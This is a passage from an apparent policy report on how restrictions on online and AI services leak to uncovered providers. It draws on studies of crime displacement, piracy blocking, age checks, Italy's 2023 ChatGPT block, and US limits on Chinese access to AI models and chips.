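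Crime fell by 10% in the comparison area, so without the project we would expect 180 crimes in the target and 90 in the buffer. The project therefore prevented 60 crimes in the target and added 9 in the buffer, even though the buffer's crime count fell slightly. The formula gives 0.01 ÷ −0.067, or −0.15, so 15% of the gain leaked. A quotient of −1 would mean displacement canceled the whole gain, while a positive quotient means the buffer zone improved too. If each crime does the same harm, the quotient is the risk leakage rate with its sign reversed. Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a project only if crime fell in the target area, since otherwise the project prevented no crime that could have moved.

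The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing works through a real project that included better lighting and fencing and early work with young people. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer zone, while the comparison area went from 308 to 318. These counts give a quotient of about 0.26, so for every four crimes the project prevented in the target, roughly one fewer occurred in the buffer. (The center prints 0.411, which does not follow from its own counts.)

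These studies come closest to measuring harm directly, because each recorded crime is itself a harm. However, the quotient misses any offender who travels beyond the buffer zone. It would also be hard to draw a buffer zone or find an unaffected comparison group for AI, because a provider on another continent is as easy to reach as one in the same city.

Low displacement of crime is also of limited reassurance for AI, because offenders can't move as easily as internet users. Many offenders act on opportunities in places they know, and finding new ones takes effort and carries some risk. Offenders who are unsure where the patrols end may also hold back outside the patrolled area, which would explain some of the diffusion. An internet user whose usual site has closed can find another within minutes and has little doubt about which sites still work.

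### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts ordered internet providers, in stages, to block websites that offered pirated films and television. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) uses those stages to compare a narrow block with broader ones. In 2012 the providers blocked a single dominant site, The Pirate Bay. Its users made more visits to other piracy sites and to sites offering virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, but did not turn to legal services.

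In November 2013 the providers blocked 19 more sites. This time total piracy fell significantly, and visits to legal subscription services rose by 12% on average, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the research, *Website Blocking Revisited*. The providers blocked another 53 sites in November 2014. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016) studied the effect using monthly data on more than 50,000 British internet users, comparing changes among heavier and lighter users of the blocked sites. Among affected users, total piracy, including piracy on sites that remained open, fell by 22%. Visits to paid legal streaming services rose by 6%, and people watched 10% more videos on free legal services funded by advertising. In the published version of the study, use of legal subscription sites rose by 7% to 12%.

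All of these figures measure use, not how much money the film industry recovered, though the rise in legal viewing suggests it recovered some.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of searching and learning. When one site is blocked, its users can go to the next most popular one, but when the 20 most popular are blocked, users have to find a site they have never heard of and work out whether it is any good, and some decide a subscription is less trouble. They also expect diminishing returns from further blocks, because the remaining pirates are more scattered or less willing to pay.

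Carbon models also predict less leakage when a policy covers more of the market, but they suggest a fairly steady decline. The British blocks suggest something closer to a threshold, since blocking one site had almost no effect and blocking 20 had a considerable one. Three rounds of blocking are too few to show where such a threshold lies. Still, a rule that binds only the most popular chatbot would probably achieve little, as the Pirate Bay block did, even if that chatbot has a large market share.

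Having to search for an uncovered provider would deter mainly casual users. Someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model does not need to search again, and a determined user has to find a suitable provider only once. Pirates also had a good legal substitute, whereas an AI rule that forbids a certain kind of answer may leave no covered provider that offers anything similar. People who still want that answer would then have to give up or go to an uncovered provider.

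### Communities that left Reddit

Users who move may also behave differently afterward. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2020) studied two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels. After Reddit imposed sanctions on them, both set up their own websites and urged their members to follow. The researchers looked for a sudden change in each community's daily activity at the time of the move and tracked changes in individual users' behavior.

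Both communities shrank, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But signs of toxicity and radicalization increased in what users from r/The_Donald wrote. The use leakage rate was therefore below 1, but the risk ratio may have been above 1, so total harm could have fallen or risen.

Average harm can rise after a move simply because the mildest members stay behind, even if nobody behaves worse than before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed individual users, so they could check whether the same people had changed, which would be more worrying. A regulator would want to know which has happened, because if only the mix of users has changed, the people who moved were already causing more harm than average before the rule. Comparing them with the average user at the covered provider then exaggerates how much harm the move added.

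The study measures use by the number of posts and active users. Its only indicators of harm come from the text of the posts, which can show that a community has become angrier but not whether anyone outside it suffered as a result.

The fall in newcomers is encouraging for regulators. A community on Reddit can attract people who came to the site for something else, while people have to find a standalone website themselves. Small AI providers may have the same difficulty attracting people, which would limit the added harm from newcomers mentioned in the first section.

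### Age checks in American states

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, and more than 20 other states followed. Pornhub, the largest such site, introduced checks in Louisiana but blocked visitors from almost all the other states with these laws. XVideos, a large competitor based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open. In this report's terms, Pornhub was a covered provider and XVideos was an uncovered one, although the laws applied to both.

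In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of age-verification laws on Google searches. They used states without such a law to estimate what searches would have been in the other states without one, and compared this with actual searches. Over three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than estimated and searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher. Searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher, while searches for the word "porn" rose by only 4.3%.

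Although the two large percentages nearly match, Pornhub lost more searches than XVideos gained, because it had started with about three times as many. For every 300 Pornhub searches before the law, about 153 disappeared and about 48 new XVideos searches appeared. The net reduction was therefore about two-thirds of the gross reduction, a leakage rate of roughly 31%. Lang and colleagues warn that the two sites make up only about 40% of the market, so searches may also have moved to sites they did not track.

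The team registered its hypotheses in advance, then repeated the analysis with different dates, methods and groups of states, producing 3,200 estimates. The fall for Pornhub and the rise for XVideos each appeared in about 98% of the relevant estimates. The rise for VPNs appeared in only 81%, and it faded quickly in Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same headline figures.

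These results measure only search interest. Searches for the two sites closely tracked their worldwide traffic, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.81, but they miss visits by people who type an address directly or use a bookmark. The data also don't show anyone's age, which is a serious gap in the evidence on laws meant to protect children.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured use with browsing records from about 550,000 American adults who had agreed to let the research company Comscore track their devices. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with those in states where it had not, before and after each closure. Because Comscore knows where a panelist lives, the records include visits made through a VPN, which would have appeared in Google's data as coming from elsewhere.

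For the 25 most popular sites, the researchers worked out what happened to the time people had spent there before the restrictions.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Already at sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 49% |
| Continued at restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | 10% |
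| Stopped | 0.49 | 10% |

About half the use took place at sites that ignored the laws, so the laws never covered it in practice. At the sites that did restrict access, time fell by 0.98 minutes, and half of this reappeared at unrestricted sites, a use leakage rate of about 50%. Another 1.41 minutes continued at the restricted sites, mostly without an age check. When that time is included, about 80% of the use that the restrictions were supposed to stop or check continued unchecked.

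Leakage in the narrow sense was thus the smaller problem. More use escaped the law because people reached the same site while appearing to be somewhere the law did not apply. The earlier definitions do not quite fit this case. The provider complied and users did not switch providers, yet the rule did not bind. An AI company that blocks a country could easily face the same situation, and its own records might show those customers as living elsewhere.

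Lang and colleagues found that searches for XVideos, an unrestricted site, rose by almost half, while Brown and colleagues found that time spent at unrestricted sites rose by only about 21%. Part of the gap arises because the first figure covers one site and the second covers several. Another likely reason is that people search for a replacement when their usual site closes, then stop searching once they know it. A surge in searches just after an AI rule takes effect could likewise overstate how much use has moved elsewhere.

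Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to fringe sites outside the top 25. For adults, this is evidence against the prediction, often made by critics of such laws, that they will drive users to the most dangerous sites. The study did not measure harm, and it does not show that the larger unrestricted sites are safe.

Comscore has no data on minors either, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers might also be hard to deter. But on desktop computers, use fell more in households with children than in households without, which suggests the opposite. The panel also misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices.

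### Age checks in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, all pornography sites have had to run effective age checks since July 2025. By that autumn, Pornhub reported losing 77% of its British visitors. The BBC could not verify this, but noted in *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* that Google searches for the site had fallen by almost half. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported that visits to pornography sites overall had fallen by almost a third. Pornhub's figure resembles a gross reduction, while Ofcom's is closer to a net one because it includes visits to other pornography sites.

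Even the fall of a third may overstate the real decline, because visitors using a VPN no longer appear to be British. According to The Independent, daily VPN users in the UK rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Interest in VPNs had also risen when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. These figures do not show what people used the VPNs for.

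Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, published in July 2026, includes estimated traffic for 58 pornography sites. Visits to sites that had introduced age checks fell sharply. Traffic to the 17 sites that never introduced them was broadly stable on average, although it rose at ten of them. These percentage increases ranged from 8% to 365%, and the largest were at sites that started with very few visitors. One site went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

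Ofcom concludes that age checks work at individual sites but not yet across the sector, because users migrate to sites without them. The traffic figures alone support this less strongly than the conclusion implies, since average traffic to the unchecked sites barely changed. However, Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services, and small increases across thousands of them would not show up in a sample of 17. Ofcom also cites the studies by Lang and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues, so its conclusion does not independently confirm theirs.

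Ofcom, the British regulator, has also worked to shrink the part of the market that British visitors can reach without age checks. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular sites had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors. Ofcom had opened investigations into 88 services, 73% of which had then added checks or blocked the UK. The piracy research suggests that this should help, because it makes unchecked sites harder to find. In Ofcom's tests in May 2026, though, a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches still led to sites with neither checks nor a block.

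Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) provides some direct evidence on children. It tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of those visited only sites with age checks, and the other half, 4% of all the children, visited at least one site without them. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted under 30 seconds, so many children were probably trying sites until one let them in.

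This is only a rough measure of use. It counts visits in which a child saw only a request to prove their age, and some VPN use interrupted the tracking. The study also has no comparable figures from before the checks, so it cannot show how much children's use fell. Only five children visited pornography sites in both this study and an earlier one. Their visits to Pornhub dropped from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the earlier study and an hour on 25 sites in the later one, including 25 minutes on a site with no age check.

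*Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (Lucy Faithfull Foundation, January 2026) reports a survey in which 45% of 1,397 adult pornography users in Britain said they had visited sites that did not comply with the age-check rules. Some would have visited those sites anyway, so 45% is an upper limit on the share who moved because of the checks, provided respondents answered honestly and knew which sites complied.

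### Where Character.AI's teenage users went

Nobody appears to have measured where minors went after Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to them in November 2025. The first section described teenagers asking for alternatives and small developers recruiting them. The other evidence helps identify where they might have gone but doesn't show how many went to each.

Some minors may never have left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, describes its enforcement of age limits as weak and mentions anecdotal signs that young users still got access. A minor who gave a false adult age would appear in the company's records as an adult, so the company could overestimate how many minors had left. Others may have stayed to use the features still open to them. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that under-18s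 can still create videos, stories and streams with the characters.

Others moved to different platforms, or at least discussed doing so. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, has a category for these discussions, which includes tools that users built to make moving easier. The study covers users of all ages and doesn't separate the effects of the ban from other reasons for leaving. The platforms that people could move to also vary. On Seewa.AI, one of the small platforms that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated, about a third of the photos that users had uploaded were tagged "intimate".

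Others probably stopped, some unwillingly. The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, so its teenage users had less than four weeks' notice. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to losing something that helped them cope. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. A rule that offered both might send fewer users to unregulated providers, if the alternatives were safe.

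The age-check studies are probably the closest guide to what happened, since they also concern free online services and a rule meant for minors, and they suggest substantial leakage. But pornography sites are largely interchangeable, whereas a teenager who has talked to the same character for months loses a relationship of sorts by switching. That attachment could make some teenagers give up and others search harder.

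Download rankings can't show whether displacement lasts. Bloomberg's *Alternative Social Media Apps Surge as Australia Teen Ban Starts* (2025) reported that less restricted apps such as Lemon8 and Yope rose to the top of Apple's chart when Australia barred under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. But a first-day download may reflect only curiosity, and many people who try an app soon abandon it. When TikTok faced a ban in the US in January 2025, more than 3 million users moved to the Chinese app Xiaohongshu within two days, but Lang and colleagues describe that move as brief.

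Researchers could measure displacement better by recording how long the same teenagers spent on each app on their devices for several months before and after a ban. Ofcom's panel shows that researchers can track children's apps and websites with their families' cooperation, though it stops at age 14 and would miss most of the teenagers Character.AI turned away. Even complete records of time spent would give only the use leakage rate, and to estimate the risk ratio, researchers would also need to know what the chatbots said to the teenagers on each service.

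## Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order that made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for four weeks in spring 2023. Several research groups have since used the episode to study how people react when they lose a popular AI service. They found signs that users adapted quickly, but nobody counted how many regained access.

### What the Garante ordered

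On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante opened an investigation that soon went beyond the bug. Its later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists four concerns. OpenAI, ChatGPT's American developer, did not properly tell people how it used their data, and it lacked a legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

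On 30 March the authority's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by withdrawing the service, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder (2023) reported. The order was addressed to OpenAI, not to internet providers, so the case resembles Pornhub's withdrawal from American states more than the British blocks on piracy sites.

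In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, the Garante set nine conditions and said it would suspend the order once OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data. It also had to let people object to this use, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and let them have false information about themselves corrected or erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations, and it had to ask users their age. The last two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

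OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, according to Fortune (2023). Most of the changes gave people more information and choice, and the chatbot itself stayed much the same. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements, and that people could send it requests in the meantime. The new age check relied on the date of birth new users entered, and users aged 13 to 17 only had to confirm that a parent had agreed.

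In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled that Italy had no authority to judge the company (PPC Land, 2026), but it did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing.

### The first study of developers

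David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, finished their first paper on the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while it was still in force. They compiled hourly records of 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these users, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. Their main finding was that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

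That estimate comes from *difference-in-differences*, a method that takes the change in a place with a new rule and subtracts the change over the same period in similar places without one. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the places equally, such as the approach of Easter. The estimate is correct only if the places would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

The output was software releases, which are finished versions that other people can download. On an average day, 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organization published one. From the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it, this share rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1.0 point in Italy, a difference of 1.2 points, or half the average daily share. Over the next three business days in the study, the difference shrank to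 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The halving applies only to releases, a much narrower measure than output. The paper's broader measures, which include code contributions, showed no statistically significant change, and developers who listed no organization showed no clear effect on any measure. Releases are also rare, so the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the fall of roughly 10% to 90%.

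Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers lost time looking for ways around the ban. To check whether Italians were trying to get around it, they used daily data on Google searches for VPNs and on users of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.

Here Kreitmeir and Raschky used a generalized version of the *synthetic control* method, which suits cases where a rule affects a single country and no other country is a close match. The standard method combines data from many countries into an artificial Italy that closely follows the real one before the rule. If the two then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect. The generalized version estimates the trends that countries share and how strongly Italy follows each. They had data for two dozen other EU countries, but only three weeks of it came from before the ban, a short period for establishing a good match.

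On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, VPN searches in Italy were 52.2 points higher than in the artificial Italy. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. The points are on Google's index of search interest, which compares a country with itself over time, so they don't measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN or the percentage rise in searches.

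Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed, while use of its unlisted ones, called bridges, rose by about 10% over the week. The paper doesn't report how many Italians used bridges before the ban, so this increase could represent very few people.

### The second study

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is a larger study that replaced the first paper and reached quite different conclusions. It covers 36,374 GitHub users and adds Spain to the comparison countries. Its main measure is whether a developer produced any output on a given day, including code changes, releases and resolved problem reports. It compares Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the ban, which leaves out Good Friday.

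Less experienced developers, those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days, they were about 10% more likely to produce something than expected from the comparison countries. Over all four days, the gain was about 8%. The quality of their work seems to have improved too, since the likelihood that a project accepted their proposed changes rose by more than a third.

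The ban had no clear effect on experienced developers' overall output, but they did slightly worse on routine work. Over the four days, the share who closed a problem report on a given day fell by 0.43 percentage points, from an average of about 2%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky favor the explanation that ChatGPT's code often contained errors that beginners struggled to notice and fix. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They accept that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. The result concerns the models of early 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones, which are far better at writing code.

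The claim that output halved does not hold in the larger sample, where overall output rose by about 5% in the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that their new estimates for releases confirm the earlier result, but this overstates the evidence. Releases fell by 0.17 percentage points across all users and by 0.32 points among experienced ones, and neither figure is significant at the usual 5% level. The second paper does not separate out developers who listed an organization, so it does not directly repeat the original test.

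The second paper reprints the estimates for VPN searches and Tor unchanged, so they still hold, but it weakens the link between them and productivity. If searching for a way around the ban had taken developers much time, the less experienced ones would probably have produced less during those days, not more.

### Lost benefits

A study of the Italian stock market suggests that investors thought the ban was costly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore, compared Italian companies with similar European ones. *A cautionary tale*, a Washington University article by Savat (2023), reports that in industries highly exposed to generative AI, the Italian companies' shares returned 8.7% less during the ban. Newer and smaller companies did worse than larger, established ones.

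This is too large to be the value of using a chatbot for one month. Investors may have feared a longer ban or further restrictions, or other events that month may have hurt the same companies. The finding is evidence that investors expected some loss, but it cannot be used as the figure for lost benefits in a full assessment of a rule. Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper also shows that the loss was uneven, since some people who lost access apparently worked better for a few days.

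### What the case shows about leakage

The timing of the VPN searches suggests that many people regained access within days and then stopped looking. Searches for alternatives to Pornhub may have followed a similar pattern. In *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) analyzed 15,005 Italian posts on X about ChatGPT and found users helping one another look for ways around the ban. They also list the 25 Google queries whose association with ChatGPT rose most. Eleven contain the word "VPN", and three appear to name other chatbots, PizzaGPT and Nova.

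None of this evidence measures the share of use that continued. As with the age checks, searches measure only interest, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that they could not get daily figures for VPN use. VPN companies' figures for growth in demand are weak evidence because the companies profit from appearing popular. A percentage increase also means little without the number of customers before the ban.

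Other research on the ban does not measure use of ChatGPT either. *Beyond Code* (2025) also follows Italian developers after ChatGPT returned, which allows a second test of its effects, but it too measures their work, not their chatbot use. Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, looks for a connection between the ban and data on internet censorship, but these data cannot show how many people reached ChatGPT.

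The nearest thing to a measurement of use comes from financial analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the later journal version of the stock-market research, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues ran analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text. Analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The software makes mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for its errors to change in Italy just as the ban began. The ban therefore seems to have stopped some use while it lasted, at least in this profession. One likely reason is that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out. Software developers on GitHub probably found it easier than most people to regain access, so their behavior is a poor guide to the general public's.

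People who used a VPN to return to ChatGPT, like Pornhub's visitors who used VPNs, had not changed provider, so they do not count as leakage. The risks that worried the Garante were much the same for them, since OpenAI could still collect their conversations and ChatGPT could still give them false information about other people. The risk ratio for this group was therefore close to one. It may have been a little higher for some, because they appeared to OpenAI to be in another country, where protections designed for Italy might not apply, and because a free VPN can carry its own privacy risks. For people who switched to a rival, the risk would have depended on how that company handled personal data.

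Part of the harm did not depend on people in Italy using ChatGPT. OpenAI had already trained its models on information about Italians, including many who had never opened ChatGPT. Blocking users in Italy did not remove that information, and users elsewhere could still ask about these people.

The block probably mattered more for putting pressure on OpenAI than for stopping use. Suppose 40% of Italian use continued through VPNs, with the same harm per use. The ban would then have prevented 60% of one month's harm from use in Italy. If harm per use fell by only 5% after ChatGPT returned and stayed at that level, that would prevent as much harm within a year. Nobody has measured either number, but evasion during the month-long block is not enough to judge whether the order worked.

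The order may also have produced some negative leakage. The Garante's requirement to provide tools for objecting to data use covered only people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered its objection and erasure form to users across Europe. The same privacy law applies throughout the EU, so OpenAI had reasons to do this apart from the order, and the form would have protected only people who used it.

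These results date from 2023, when ChatGPT had few substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe two rival chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, as still accessible, but Google had so far opened Bard only in the United States and Britain. Developers' main remaining alternative was GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also relied on OpenAI's technology. The ban was also short, and from 12 April users knew that ChatGPT might return by the end of the month, so they had little reason to settle on another service. A similar block today would probably send fewer people back to the same provider and more to others, because many rival services and downloadable models are now available.

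## American limits on China's access to AI models and chips

American limits on China's access to AI have lasted for years, much longer than Italy's month-long block on one service. The leading American developers do not offer their models in China, and US export rules restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies need to train and run models of their own. Both limits leak, though the evidence on models consists mostly of prices and one study of scientists. Several groups have estimated how many chips smugglers bring in, and those estimates can be used to calculate a rough leakage rate.

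American companies set the limits on access to their models. OpenAI does not allow the use of ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking access from those countries more strictly. Google does not offer its Gemini models in China either. Beijing has also told big Chinese technology companies not to offer ChatGPT, so the American companies' policies are not the only reason that Chinese people use these models less than they might.

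The US limits China's access to chips by law. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, nearly all of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 (The Wire China, 2026). A new rule tightened the controls again in November 2026.

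*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy frontier AI for military and civilian purposes. Nobody can directly count the harm the limits are meant to prevent. The studies below measure use leakage by counting users or chips, but estimating the risk ratio requires judgment.

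### The gray market for models

In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise openly, and IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes rapid growth. A security firm has counted more than 80,000 servers that support this trade and hide the real customers from the American developers (Markovic, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, 2026). None of these accounts gives the number of customers or the volume of use, and neither can be inferred from the server count because a server may have thousands of users or none.

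The prices are remarkable. In June 2026, Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found that the ten cheapest of 49 resellers offered median discounts of 94% to 98% from the official list. One package gave $3,333 worth of Anthropic's services for 425 yuan, or a little over $60. (Lenhard puts this at $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, but the 0.13 is the price in yuan of a dollar's worth of usage.)

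The gray market is far cheaper than the official service, so price does not deter buyers, whereas a ban usually raises prices and drives some buyers away. The low price also attracts people who would never have paid the list price. If the American companies opened in China tomorrow, many of the resellers' customers would not pay them twenty or thirty times as much. Even an exact count of gray-market use would therefore overstate how much legal use the ban had displaced.

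No reseller could pay the full list price for long while charging customers 3% of it. Some must be getting access for much less, through fraud or other means, and some may not provide the model they advertise. A customer sees only the text that comes back and cannot easily tell which model wrote it, so a reseller can save money by sending requests to a cheaper one. Where this happens, some apparent leakage of Claude or ChatGPT use is really use of another model, possibly one that is legal in China.

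The buyers include software developers, and Lenhard describes the service as good enough for businesses. For most buyers the risk ratio is probably near one, since the American model still refuses the same requests, although its developer will find it harder to spot a pattern of abuse if it cannot tell users apart. Chinese AI companies, however, can train their own models on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, lists distillation with smuggled and rented chips as one of three American inputs that have kept Chinese developers close behind the leaders. Distillation can do more harm per use than ordinary use because it moves some of the model's abilities into another model whose safeguards the American developer does not control.

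### Scientists who used ChatGPT where it was unavailable

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists used ChatGPT less in countries where OpenAI does not allow it. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart, which was possible because early ChatGPT overused words such as "delve". They then ran the software on preprints (papers posted online before peer review), including about 78,000 from after ChatGPT's release. Of those from restricted countries, more than 80% came from China.

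By August 2023, the software detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. After controlling for subject and month, use over the whole period was 7.9 percentage points higher in restricted countries for biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher for a sample made up mostly of computing, physics and mathematics. Few of these scientists could have been using a legal Chinese substitute, because the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, did not open to the general public until the end of August 2023.

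The Chinese figure might have been even higher without the ban, because scientists who are not native English speakers gain more from a tool that polishes their English. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher in the restricted countries, by 2.2 points. This only partly answers the objection, because countries with a similar need for help with English can still differ in how hard their universities push scientists to publish in it.

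Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between restricted and other countries in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. This period should offer the cleanest test because ChatGPT had no major rival, but there was very little use anywhere for a restriction to reduce. The software flagged abstracts only slightly more often than it had wrongly flagged abstracts written before ChatGPT existed.

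The study measures ChatGPT use only through the wording of abstracts, so it would miss any difference in how much scientists with and without legal access used it for other tasks, such as writing code. Scientists may also try harder than other workers to get around access limits. Even so, the result shows that a country without legal access can still have a substantial number of users. Most of the scientists who got around the limits presumably used ChatGPT itself rather than another provider, as did the Italians who turned to VPNs.

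### How many chips smugglers bring in

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first widely cited estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be about 10% of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. CNAS extrapolated from known cases with a model that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number. Its researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

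*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, extends the estimate through 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

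Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. In the first, it started with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracted an allowance for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled up the result on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. This gave a median of about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each seems to handle, which gave about 700,000.

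The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, but both use some of the same cases, and the second borrows parts of the CNAS model. Two alleged cases account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 chips. In one, a Singaporean company's data centers held about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported, and reporters concluded from this that chips were missing. The detection rate is based on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

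Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though the two countries' statistics can differ for other reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, concludes that its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, since it includes only those named in six months of available records.

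Cases that have led to convictions are tiny by comparison. In December 2025 the US government announced an investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and officials had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Axios (2025) quotes the department saying that the owner and others "exported and attempted to export at least $160 million" of H100 and H200 chips. That figure includes attempts, so it is not the value of the chips that arrived. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case as reaching China, less than 0.3% of its median estimate.

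### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips located in other countries. This was generally legal until November 2026, and the smuggling estimates don't include it. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that data centers abroad supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. It also cites a projection, made before the November rule by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this capacity abroad would be about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later.

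Both figures are uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound in effect assumes that Chinese customers could be renting most of the compute that American developers do not use themselves. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers but, unlike smugglers, they keep records that a government could request.

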